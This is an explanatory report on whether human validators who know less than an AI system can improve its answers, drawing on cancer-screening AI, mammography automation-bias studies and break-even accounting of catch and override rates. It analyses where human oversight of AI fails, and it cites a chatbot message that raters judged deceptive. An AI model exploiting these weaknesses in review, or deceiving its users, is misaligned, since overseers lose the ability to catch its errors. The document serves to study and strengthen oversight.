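# How organizations verify AI answers when the human checker is less expert than the system

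## What it means for the checker to know less than the system

In human review of AI output, a person called the validator, or reviewer, must approve an AI system's answer before an organization acts on it. Hospitals, law firms and software companies use such review, and legislators often require it. Review is easy to justify when the validator knows more than the system, but in a growing number of tasks the validator knows less. AI systems have beaten the average radiologist at finding certain cancers on scans, and they have outscored lawyers on legal research. In such tasks, whether approval still makes an answer safer depends on what the validator lacks.

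A university hospital in Ningbo, in eastern China, has used an AI system called PANDA since November 2024 to look for pancreatic cancer in non-contrast CT scans, which use no injected dye and show the pancreas poorly. Researchers affiliated with the technology company Alibaba built the system. Yicai Global's *Chinese Hospital Takes AI Leap, Detects Six Early Cases of Pancreatic Cancer* describes a 65-year-old man who came in after three days of dizziness. Doctors saw nothing abnormal on his ultrasound or CT scan, but PANDA then marked a 1.5 cm lesion in the area of the pancreas. Wang reports in *AI technology PANDA is helping doctors find deadly tumours in China* that the surgeon Zhu Kelei and his team review every scan the system marks as high-risk and decide whether to call the patient in. A doctor who decides to do so is approving an answer that the scan's first readers did not produce,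 and perhaps could not have.

By early 2026 the system had analysed more than 180,000 scans and raised about 1,400 alerts. The doctors followed up about 300 of these, found about two dozen cancers, and dismissed the other 1,100 or so alerts. The dismissed patients may all have been healthy and been spared a frightening phone call, or a few may have tumours that the doctors could not see. To find out, someone must establish which patients had cancer, because the number of alerts doesn't show this. Evaluators therefore need a reference standard, which is whatever they treat as the correct answer when they score a system or a person, such as a biopsy, a later outcome or the verdict of an expert panel.

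### Defining and measuring the gap

The expertise gap is the system's accuracy minus the unaided validator's accuracy on the same items, scored against an independent standard. If the system gets S of n items right and the validator, working alone, gets V right, the gap is (S − V) / n. The items must be the same because one batch of scans may be harder than another. The validator must work unaided because a person who has seen the system's answer may copy it. The standard must be independent because if a hospital counts the validator's own signature as the truth, the validator will always score 100%.

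Accuracy is a crude measure, however, and most studies report more detailed ones. *PancDS in Real‐World Practice* tested a system that distinguishes pancreatic cancer from an inflammatory mass that resembles it. Of 151 patients, 136 had cancer and 15 had the inflammatory mass. The study treated the inflammatory mass as the condition to find.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of true cases that the system flags | 9 of 15 (60.0%) |
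| Specificity | Share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged | 134 of 136 (98.5%) |
| Precision | Share of flagged items that are true cases | 9 of 11 (81.8%) |
| Accuracy | Share of all answers that are right | 143 of 151 (94.7%) |

A rule that called every mass a cancer would have reached 90% accuracy on these patients without finding a single inflammatory mass. Lawyers who review documents speak of recall and precision, where a true case is a relevant document. (In breast screening, confusingly, "recall" means calling a woman back for tests.)

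The PANORAMA study is a model of how to measure the gap between checker and system. *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection* (Alves, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI system with 68 radiologists on scans from 391 patients, 144 of whom had pancreatic cancer. The reference standard was tissue examination and at least three years of follow-up. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve was 0.92 for the system and 0.88 for the pooled radiologists. This measure is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with cancer receives a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen patient without it.

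Expressing this as a gap in accuracy requires a fixed threshold for flagging cancer. OncoDaily's *Findings from the PANORAMA study* reports that, at a threshold close to routine practice, the system missed 13 cancers and the radiologists missed 21, at the same specificity. The system was therefore right about eight more of the 391 patients, an expertise gap of about two percentage points. Among the patients with cancer, the gap was nearly six points. In a population where one person in a hundred has the disease, the same difference in sensitivity would change overall accuracy by less than a tenth of a point.

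When a condition is rare, a system can be better than the checker at detecting it and still be less accurate overall. REDMOD, a Mayo Clinic system, looks for pancreatic cancer on scans that radiologists had read as normal months or years before the diagnosis. Its sensitivity was 73% against the radiologists' 39%, according to BMJ Group's *Offers potential to shift diagnosis to early stage, treatable disease, say researchers*. The ASCO Post's *AI Model Enables Earlier Detection of Pancreatic Cancer on Routine CT Scans* gives the system's specificity as 81.1% but gives none for the radiologists, so these figures show a gap in sensitivity but can't show which is more accurate overall. If one patient in a hundred had cancer, a reader who called every scan normal would be right 99% of the time and REDMOD about 81%. An organization should therefore measure the gap between system and checker separately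 for each kind of error, on the mix of cases its validators see.

The organization should also measure the gap in expertise between checker and system task by task. In the reader study in *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning*, PANDA beat the average of 33 readers by 34.1 points in sensitivity and 6.3 in specificity at identifying the most common pancreatic cancer. Yet Zhu told Wang that the model still cannot compare to a pancreatic specialist, because it sometimes flags pancreatitis and cannot tell whether a tumour started in the pancreas or spread there. Both can be true because the study gave its readers a non-contrast scan and the patient's age and sex, while a practising specialist can order better images and examine the patient. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite a comparison in which an earlier generation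 of AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, and half as high when both had 32 hours.

### Accuracy, time and the ability to evaluate

The expertise gap concerns the answers that validators would give on their own. A shortage of time or information is a separate handicap, which can affect even an expert who is more accurate than the system. PANORAMA's radiologists worked without clinical histories or earlier scans, so their score may understate how well they do in a clinic. Time runs short because AI systems produce work much faster than people can read it. Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, points out that a system can generate a 20-page report in seconds, while validating it takes hours. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that when reviewers have more work than they can handle, they keep approving at the same rate but stop examining, so the institution still appears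 to function from outside. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a report that an AI system at the payments company Stripe produces more than 1,300 code changes a week that go through human review, but notes that this number doesn't show whether the review changed any verdict.

Extra hours or the missing file can help a validator who lacks time or information. They help less when the validator cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one even with the evidence in hand. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) showed people a detailed list of the steps an AI agent had taken, and the people still missed small errors with large effects. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates the two conditions. The relevant cues must reach the overseer in time, and the overseer must be able to notice them and tell them apart. REDMOD is close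 to a pure case of the second condition failing. Ajit Goenka, the study's senior author, says in a Mayo Clinic statement that the system finds the signature of cancer in a "normal-appearing pancreas", so a radiologist could study such a scan for hours and still not see it.

### Producing an answer and checking one

The problem is older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) observed that engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to monitor whether it is working. The computer weighs too many factors too quickly for the operator to follow. If engineers use it because human judgement is inadequate, the operator cannot reliably judge which of its decisions to accept. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge concluded. Monitoring also erodes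 the skill it requires, because people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. Bainbridge feared that the operators of 1983 were relying on skills from years of manual work that their successors would never do.

Bainbridge's conclusion follows if the only way to check a decision is to make it again. Bara denies this, saying that reviewers need not match the system at producing answers and need only verify them, which is "a different, generally easier cognitive task". But elsewhere in the same paper Bara writes that validating AI output takes exactly the skills of an organization's most skilled people. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026), a paper on university mathematics, explains how these statements can both be true, of different answers. Some checks are bounded, meaning that they confirm a proposed answer with little work and without reconstructing it. A student who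 could never have found a vector v that the matrix A only stretches by a factor λ can still multiply and see whether Av = λv. Other checks are unbounded. Deciding whether an exponential or a logistic curve is the right model of a growth process takes roughly the competence of the person who built the model, and sometimes more, because a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid.

Bara's example is a programmer who cannot write an optimal sorting routine but can verify that one works. The output must be in order and contain the same entries as the input. A few lines of code can test both on a million random lists, and the programmer need not understand the routine. But the test covers only the lists the programmer thought to try, whereas a machine-checked proof would cover every list. Speed is harder to establish than correctness. The simplest version of quicksort, a standard method,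 is fast on shuffled lists and very slow on lists that are already in order, and a programmer who does not know this may never run the test that reveals it. Even in this easy case, choosing the checks takes some expertise.

When a system marks a faint shadow on a scan, a doctor may well recognize something they would have missed alone, because they only have to judge one spot instead of searching the whole organ. Diane Simeone, a pancreatic surgeon, told Wang that some of the tumours PANDA caught should have been "super obvious" to well-trained radiologists. But the doctor may see nothing recognizable in a spot flagged by REDMOD, which works from statistical features of tissue texture. They can still check the flag by ordering another test, such as a contrast scan or a biopsy, but false alarms cause healthy patients worry and needless procedures. When the system reports that a scan is clean,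 it marks no spot, so a doctor who wants to check the report has to search the whole scan, as they would without the system.

The lawyer has a harder problem. Suppose a partner asks whether an AI-written memo left out a controlling case, a decision that binds the court. Checking the cases the memo cites is a bounded task, because the lawyer can open each one and see whether it exists and supports the point. But the memo does not point to the cases it omits, so the lawyer must already know the law or research it afresh. A new search can reveal a missing binding decision, but the law is so large that finding nothing does not prove the memo complete. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) presents a tool that matches the facts in a summary to the transcript of sworn testimony. A patient reader can find an omission there because everything the summary could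 have left out is in the transcript.

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, extend the lawyer's predicament to most of the analysis that police forces might hand to general-purpose AI. They argue that reviewers can find an error only if they already know the correct analysis or derive it themselves. Reviewers who already know it don't need the system, and those who must derive it repeat the work that the system was supposed to save. This argument is strong for omissions and slanted framing, but it goes too far for claims that a reviewer can check one at a time, since anyone who opens the source can find a wrong date or a misquoted statute. Relins and Birks are right, however, that an analysis can mislead without any single element being wrong. A validator who has confirmed every date in a report may still not know whether its conclusion follows.

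### The argument for human review

Two rates describe how well a validator checks. The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong answers that the validator rejects, and the wrongful override rate is the share of its right answers that the validator rejects. The PancDS system gave 8 wrong answers and 143 right ones. A validator who rejected 4 of the wrong answers and 10 of the right ones would have a catch rate of 50% and a wrongful override rate of 7%. Neither rate means much alone, since a validator who rejects everything catches every error but also overrides every right answer.

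*Beyond AI advice* (2026) handles the same problem with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to discriminate from their readiness to say yes. It counts acceptances where the two rates above count rejections. Translated into rejections, its index of discrimination is

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(wrongful override rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The validator in the example scores about 1.5. One who rejects answers at random scores zero, however many they reject. An instruction to "be stricter" may raise both rates together and leave d′ where it was. Wrong answers from a good system are rare, so an organization may wait a long time to learn its validators' catch rate; Bara suggests planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers find.

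With these terms, the argument that human review makes AI output safer comes down to four premises.

1. The validator can tell wrong answers from right ones often enough. In Ningbo, this means that the cancers lie among the 300 alerts that the doctors pursued and not among the 1,100 that they dismissed.
2. The validator's confidence tracks this ability. A doctor has to know on which scans their own eye is a guide and on which only another test will do.
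3. Disagreements end on the side of the truth. When the system flags a scan and the doctor sees nothing, the doctor should prevail if right and yield if wrong.
4. The organization gives the validator time, authority and a reason to check. Zhu told Wang that the hospital lacks the staff to contact every patient who needs follow-up, so even a correct judgement there may come to nothing.

All four are factual claims about particular people in a particular workplace. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI in drug development, accordingly treats human review as a control that itself needs validation. It lists workload, incomplete information and automation bias among the things that can weaken that review. Automation bias is accepting a machine's answer when one's own evidence should have led to rejecting it.

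*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) offers a better-known list. As *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) summarizes it, an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Epistemic access is roughly the ability to tell wrong answers from right ones, and the other conditions cover authority and the will to use it. The list does not separately include confidence or how disagreements are resolved. These matter most when the system is usually right, because a validator with full access and authority and the best intentions can still overrule the better answer.

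## When review by a weaker checker improves the result

The hypothetical validator described above rejected 4 of the PancDS system's 8 wrong answers and 10 of its 143 right ones. PancDS chooses between two diagnoses, so rejecting one means accepting the other. The review therefore corrects 4 answers and spoils 10, and accuracy falls from 94.7% to 90.7%. This happens even though the validator catches half of the errors and accepts 93% of the right answers. Because the system gives about 18 right answers for every wrong one, rejecting even a small share of the right answers can add more errors than the validator removes by catching a large share of the wrong ones.

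### The break-even condition

Let a be the system's accuracy, so that a share 1 − a of its answers are wrong. The validator catches a fraction h of the wrong answers (the catch rate) and puts a right answer in place of a fraction r of those. Review therefore corrects a share (1 − a)·h·r of all answers. The validator also rejects a fraction f of the right answers (the wrongful override rate). If every right answer that the validator overrides becomes a wrong one, review spoils a share a·f. The net effect is

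change in accuracy = (1 − a)·h·r − a·f.

Accuracy does not change when the validator catches an error but replaces it with another. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) applies the same accounting to methods that depart from a majority vote, subtracting "regressions" from "rescues" and dividing by the number of cases.

Review raises accuracy when f, the share of right answers that the validator spoils, is smaller than (1 − a)·h·r / a, where a is the system's accuracy. Suppose the validator catches half of the errors (h = 0.5) and corrects 80% of those (r = 0.8). A system with 80% accuracy gives 200 wrong answers in 1,000, of which the validator catches 100 and corrects 80. Review then lowers accuracy only if the validator spoils more than 80 of the 800 right answers, or 10%. With a system that is 95% accurate, the same validator corrects only 20 answers and has 950 right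 ones to spoil, so the limit drops to about 2.1%.

| System accuracy | Answers corrected per 1,000 | Review helps if f is below |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 10% |
| 90% | 40 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 20 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 4 | 0.4% |

A validator who wrongly overrides 5% of right answers raises the accuracy of the 80% system by four percentage points but lowers that of the 95% system by almost three. An organization that upgrades its system but keeps the same review procedure can therefore turn a useful check into a harmful one, even if its validators are as careful as before.

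The assumption that overriding a right answer makes it wrong holds for yes-or-no questions. It overstates the harm when several answers are acceptable or when a rejection leads to a further test. A lawyer who needlessly rewrites a sound contract clause may produce another sound clause. A doctor who doubts a correct flag and orders a contrast scan has caused delay and expense, but has not yet made a mistake. If half of the overridden right answers end up right anyway, the validator can override twice as many right answers and cause the same number of errors.

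The formula also shows that validators who are less accurate than the system can improve on it only if they override it where they are more likely to be right and defer to it elsewhere. If they always substitute their own answer when they disagree, the final accuracy is their own, and review lowers the result by exactly the expertise gap.

Measured rates suggest that improving results through review is hard. *EduPanel* (2026) tested an AI judge of teaching videos by planting errors in its output and asking experts how much they agreed with it. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and rejected 10% of the correct outputs. Even if they had corrected every error they caught, review at those rates would improve results only if the system was right less than about 81% of the time.

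*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports on a stronger system, a lie-detection model with about 90% accuracy. Participants who saw its predictions were right only 76% of the time. The formula implies that they overrode roughly 15% of the model's right answers, or more if they corrected any of its errors. Even a validator who corrected every error could override only 11% of the right answers before the result became less accurate than the model alone.

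Reviewers can also catch more of the AI's errors and still produce a worse result. In *Beyond AI advice*, people who had already reached their own answer rejected the AI's opposing advice 80% of the time when it was wrong. When a second person instead broke ties between a human and an AI that had answered independently, that person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong. Tie-breaking was still more accurate overall. The AI was right far more often than wrong, and people who had committed to an answer seldom gave it up for a better one.

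### When one mistake costs more than another

Accuracy counts all mistakes alike, and organizations usually don't. Let M be the cost of a wrong answer that gets through and F the cost of overriding a right one. Review is then worthwhile, leaving aside the validator's wages, when

(1 − a)·h·r·M > a·f·F.

If the validator of the 95% system wrongly overrides 4% of right answers, review corrects 20 of every 1,000 answers and spoils 38, so accuracy falls by 1.8 points. But review still does more good than harm if a missed error is more than 1.9 times as harmful as a wrongful override. In cancer screening, a missed tumour may be far worse than an unnecessary follow-up scan. If it is ten times as bad, the 20 corrections prevent as much harm as 200 unnecessary scans would do, which outweighs the 38 that the validator causes.

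Review can also raise accuracy and still do net harm. With the 80% system and a 5% wrongful override rate, review corrects 80 answers and spoils 40. This is a net harm if a false alarm does more than twice as much harm as a missed error, as it might when an alarm leads to major surgery or a criminal charge. The ratio of M to F is a judgement about harm, so it can't be found by experiments on reviewers. An organization should settle it before looking at its review data, because almost any review procedure looks worthwhile under some ratio.

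### Different mistakes, and how help removes them

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how often people could correct a model's answers and how often they would spoil them. They used 3,957 items from eight datasets, including tasks such as checking facts, judging whether a chatbot's message was deceptive and deciding whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters and usually took the most common answer among three raters as the human verdict. Unaided groups of three scored 62.5%, and the model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 65.3%.

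The groups and the model had similar totals but made different mistakes. Only the groups were right on 12.7% of the items, and only the model was right on 15.5%. A perfect selector, which picks the right answer whenever either side has it, would reach 78.0%. In the formula's terms, the groups had the right answer on about 37% of the model's errors and a wrong one on about 24% of its right answers. Accuracy would have fallen by 2.8 points if the groups had prevailed in every disagreement, and risen by 12.7 points if they had prevailed only when they were right.

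Human corrections of Sonnet's answers are good evidence that a weaker checker can help. People were less accurate overall than either Sonnet or a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. On robot tasks that spelled out the objects and actions, people rightly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet rightly refused only two that people accepted. Sonnet did better on the safe instructions, accepting 15 that people needlessly refused, while people accepted one that Sonnet needlessly refused. Whoever deploys such a robot would presumably consider accepting an unsafe instruction worse than refusing a safe one.

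The perfect selector is a theoretical benchmark, however. Shi and colleagues tried to approximate it with routers, which are rules that choose between the human and the model answer on each item, mostly by comparing their confidence. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-model pairing. Even when they picked the best-performing rule for each combination after the fact, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. One router, fitted to Gemini's answers, always chose the model and so missed all 418 corrections that people could have made. Model confidence was a poor guide on the unsafe robot tasks. In 39 cases where people were right, Sonnet had given the same wrong answer all five times, so the router kept it.

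Helping the raters did not solve the problem. In one form of assistance, the model offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short reason, and the rater chose. The groups' overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but their answers became more like the model's. Their accuracy rose by 7.3 points on items the model got right and fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items it got wrong. With these assisted groups, even a perfect selector would reach only about 72% accuracy.

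One item shows the mechanism. A chatbot told a user that someone of the user's demographic was "statistically less likely" to have an eating disorder, which presumes the user is male. It then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters correctly called this deceptive. The three assisted raters saw a reason for each verdict, including the correct one, but two of them decided the chatbot had been honest.

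A second form of assistance split each task into smaller questions and left the uncertain ones to the rater. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on tasks that Gemini, the assisting model, got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On one dataset, the model had already answered 96% of the smaller questions, so the raters were mostly reading its answers.

These comparisons between conditions are observational. Shi and colleagues collected data for the conditions in separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random, so the assisted raters may have differed from the unaided ones. The raters were also crowd workers, and domain experts might keep more of their own correct judgements. The researchers had also chosen tasks on which models still made many mistakes.

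*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, gives partial support. Raters saw a model's two leading answers on 122 items the model was unsure about. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on items the model got right and did not change significantly on items it got wrong. In both studies, the help worked mainly on items the model already had right, but only the later study found that it made people worse at correcting errors.

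### The earlier baseline

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) was the standard reference on this question for two years. The meta-analysis pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to a validator's role.

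On average, people working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

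In two tasks from a single research group, combining people with the AI beat the AI alone only when people were the more accurate of the two. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In classifying images of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. The break-even formula gives another reason to expect this pattern, since a stronger system leaves the checker fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil.

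To find out whether its review step makes AI output safer, an organization has to compare the reviewed output with the unreviewed output. A study showing that doctors do better with an AI system than without it shows that the system helps the doctors, but not whether their review improves the system's output.

The sizes of these effects may not carry over to current systems. Margondai and colleagues point out that most of the experiments predate the leading large language models, many used simple classifiers, and the results varied enormously. The experiments may also have made people look worse than they need be, because people need feedback to learn when to trust the AI, and most of the studies didn't provide it. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis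 and found that only 10 had conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case.

In experiments that showed people the AI's explanations but gave them no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With feedback, they did better by an estimated 0.30, though the uncertainty range includes zero. The comparison is correlational because no experiment deliberately varied feedback. It is encouraging for jobs in which people soon learn whether they were right. But a validator who passes a clean scan or a legal memo may wait years to find out, so the result without feedback is probably the better guide for that work.

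### Shared evidence and shared mistakes

Two judges have correlated errors when they tend to make mistakes on the same items, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Correlated errors lower the catch rate because the validator is more likely to be wrong on the items the system gets wrong. In Shi and colleagues' data, the groups would have been right and the model wrong on 21.7% of the items if the groups' mistakes had been independent of the model's. The actual figure was 12.7%, no doubt partly because some questions are hard for everyone.

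*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much agreement strengthens a diagnosis when errors are independent. A disease affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and each wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one has examined the patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both flag it independently, the chance is 83.1%. But if both read the same scan and always mistake the same harmless shadows for disease, the second flag adds nothing and the chance is still 6.5%.

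Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating such overlapping opinions as independent. Amin and colleagues model each party's knowledge as a set of cues about the truth. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. Seeing the AI's answer can never make a person do worse on average if they take full account of the overlap, since they can discount whatever they already knew. If they neglect it, they count the shared cues twice.

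Let P be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, H that of the person's evidence and A that of the AI's, where precision is one divided by the variance. With T = P + H + A, the expected squared error of a person who neglects the overlap is

1/T + 2λA/T².

The first term is the error they would have if the two sources were independent, and the second is the error added by overlap. If P and H are both 1 and two-thirds of the AI's cues overlap with the person's, an AI with a precision below about 0.7 makes the person worse than they would be alone, because it mostly repeats evidence they already have. Between about 0.7 and 1.1, the person with the AI does better than either alone. Above 1.1, the AI does better by itself, so on these assumptions the person stops improving the result once the AI's evidence is slightly better than their own.

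Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, also model distrust, using the weight β that a person gives to the AI's evidence, where 1 means no discount. A weak AI can harm a person who neglects overlap only if the overlap λ exceeds 1 − β/2. That threshold is 50% for someone with full trust and 75% for someone who gives the AI half weight. Distrust therefore protects people from double-counting a weak system's evidence, but with a strong system it harms them because they discount evidence they don't have themselves.

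Kong and colleagues examined which habit mattered in practice by analysing an experiment in which crowd workers answered multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with an AI. Workers paired with the model GPT-4o answered 85.1% correctly, while GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%. The estimated overlap was small and, judging by the data, workers did not ignore it completely. The larger fault was automation neglect, or giving a machine's answer less weight than its accuracy warrants. Workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. When their own answer differed from GPT-4o's, they followed GPT-4o 70% of the time. A simulated rule that weighed the two sides' confidence followed it 92% of the time and reached 87.7% accuracy.

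The same kind of rule did 1.4 points worse than the actual workers when the partner was Llama-3.1-8b, a weaker model. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the workers being able to read and judge the AI's reasoning, which the rule could not do. The experiment therefore supports deferring more to a strong system, but not deferring to AI in general. It also doesn't settle how much double-counting matters in professional work, because a radiologist and an AI system that read the same image share far more evidence than a crowd worker and a chatbot answering a physics question.

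### Why rare errors are harder to catch

So far we have assumed that the catch rate stays fixed as the system improves. In practice it probably falls, because people are more likely to miss things that appear rarely, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target dropped from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

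Adding more reviewers does not necessarily help. In one study from *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), individuals labeling images missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of the images contained one. Pooling their judgments made the results worse, because a majority vote amplifies errors when each person is more likely to be wrong than right.

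Fatigue only partly explains the misses. In classic vigilance studies, people watch for a brief signal and may be inattentive when it comes. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image, by contrast, stays on the screen until the reader moves on. One cause of the misses is that people who rarely find anything start answering "nothing there" too quickly.

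Reliable machines make people more complacent. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people noticed more of an automated system's failures when the system failed more often. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of a failure.

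Most of this research concerns searches for objects or the monitoring of machinery, so applying it to the review of AI answers is an inference. If it does apply, better systems reduce the benefit of review in two ways: they make fewer errors, and reviewers catch a smaller share of those errors. Suppose that the catch rate halves, from 50% to 25%, as the system improves from 80% to 95% accuracy. The wrongful override rate that review can tolerate then drops from 10% to about 1%. If the catch rate stayed at 50%, the tolerable rate would drop only to 2.1%.

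When targets are rare, people miss more of them but also raise fewer false alarms, which suggests that they have become less willing to report a target, not simply less able to see one. Some of this reluctance is sensible for a validator whose only goal is accuracy. The PancDS validator had a discrimination index (d′) of about 1.5. Under the standard equal-variance model of signal detection, a validator with that ability maximizes accuracy by rejecting an answer only when it is more likely to be wrong than right. Because errors are so rare, few answers look suspicious enough to reject. Under this rule, the validator would catch about 12% of the errors, wrongly override about 0.4% of the right answers, and raise accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points.

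That is a small gain for reading every case, and 88% of the errors remain. If missed errors do serious harm, the validator should reject more readily, but people who rarely see errors tend to reject less readily. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports testing seven interventions against this prevalence effect. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also raised false alarms. Such training suits a screening programme that can tolerate false alarms. If the system is 95% accurate and missed errors and false alarms do roughly equal harm, the training could easily push a validator past the 2.1% limit.

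### Purposes other than accuracy

Organizations may also require review for reasons that the break-even formula leaves out. A patient or a litigant may want a human being to take responsibility for a decision, explain it and reconsider it. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that legal, ethical or safety reasons sometimes rule out full automation. The relevant comparison is then between a person working with AI and a person working alone, and in their meta-analysis the AI systems usually helped.

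Yet several of these purposes depend on the validator's ability to catch errors. *Flow-by-Flow* notes that under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, overseers are expected to be able to detect and address anomalies. It also cites researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a machine's failure despite having no real control over it. A doctor who signs reports with errors they could not have seen can be blamed for them but does not make the patient any safer.

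*Flow-by-Flow* raises a different worry about relying on averages. Where errors do severe harm, what matters is how many there are, and a more accurate system can produce more of them if people use it more. If a system improves from 80% to 95% accuracy while its workload grows from 1,000 answers to 10,000, the number of wrong answers rises from 200 to 500. This is a good reason to check accurate systems, but not to use a check that adds more harm than it removes.

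Where accountability is a separate goal from accuracy, an institution can use the formula to calculate how many extra errors human review would produce. In the earlier example of a 95% accurate system and a 4% wrongful override rate, review led to 18 more wrong answers per 1,000. An institution might accept that to have a responsible person behind each decision. It should also ask whether it can have the responsible person without the extra errors, for instance by making a named official answerable for the system's use and giving people who dispute its answers a human hearing.

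## Radiologists reading with AI

Radiologists who defer too much to AI (automation bias) catch fewer of its errors, and those who give it too little weight (automation neglect) override more of its correct answers. Researchers have found signs of both, sometimes in the same radiologists, and either can lead a radiologist to introduce more errors than they correct. Yet in a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, a breast screening programme that used AI found more cancers than the standard programme and took far less of the radiologists' time.

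### Accepting wrong answers

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which sorts them by how suspicious they look. An AI system appeared to suggest a grade for each one, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
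|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced readers scored 37 points lower when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

The table's middle column shows that readers also departed from correct suggestions 18% to 20% of the time. Across the 40 test mammograms, the rates in the table give the three groups an overall accuracy of about 62%, 64% and 71%. The sham system was right on 70%, so only the most experienced group did as well as someone would have by copying every suggestion.

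Simulating the system let the researchers collect 324 readings made with wrong advice from a few dozen mammograms. A real system that erred once in 20 scans would have needed 240 scans per reader to produce 12 errors. But a simulation with a 30% error rate can't show how often bias causes mistakes in a clinic, or whether a real system does more good than harm. It may understate the danger, because real systems often fail on scans that are hard for people too, and frequent errors may keep readers more alert than rare ones. It may also overstate it, because ten correct suggestions in a row taught the readers to trust the system just before it became unreliable.

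The experiment also had no comparison with unaided reading, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes. If the 12 mammograms were unusually hard, the radiologists might have graded many wrongly even without a suggestion.

An eye-tracking study published in July 2026 made that comparison. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* attributes it to a group led by Adnan Taib at the University of Nottingham. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that the test set had 60 mammograms, including 14 on which the AI had missed a cancer and 14 on which it had raised a false alarm. When the AI missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 39%, compared with 71% when they read without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that they looked at these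 cases less often and for less time. This is stronger evidence of automation bias, because the readers could find most of these cancers without AI.

Attention also explains why AI can help the same radiologists. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support, and spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. Looking where the system points saves effort and helps them find more cancers when the system marks them, but they spend less time searching the areas where an unmarked cancer would be.

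In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) used real mistakes made by a commercial system for detecting aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries that can burst. They selected 20 brain scans, including ten on which the system had marked at least one harmless loop or branch of an artery as an aneurysm. Nine readers judged every scan twice, once with the AI's marks and once without, at least four weeks apart.

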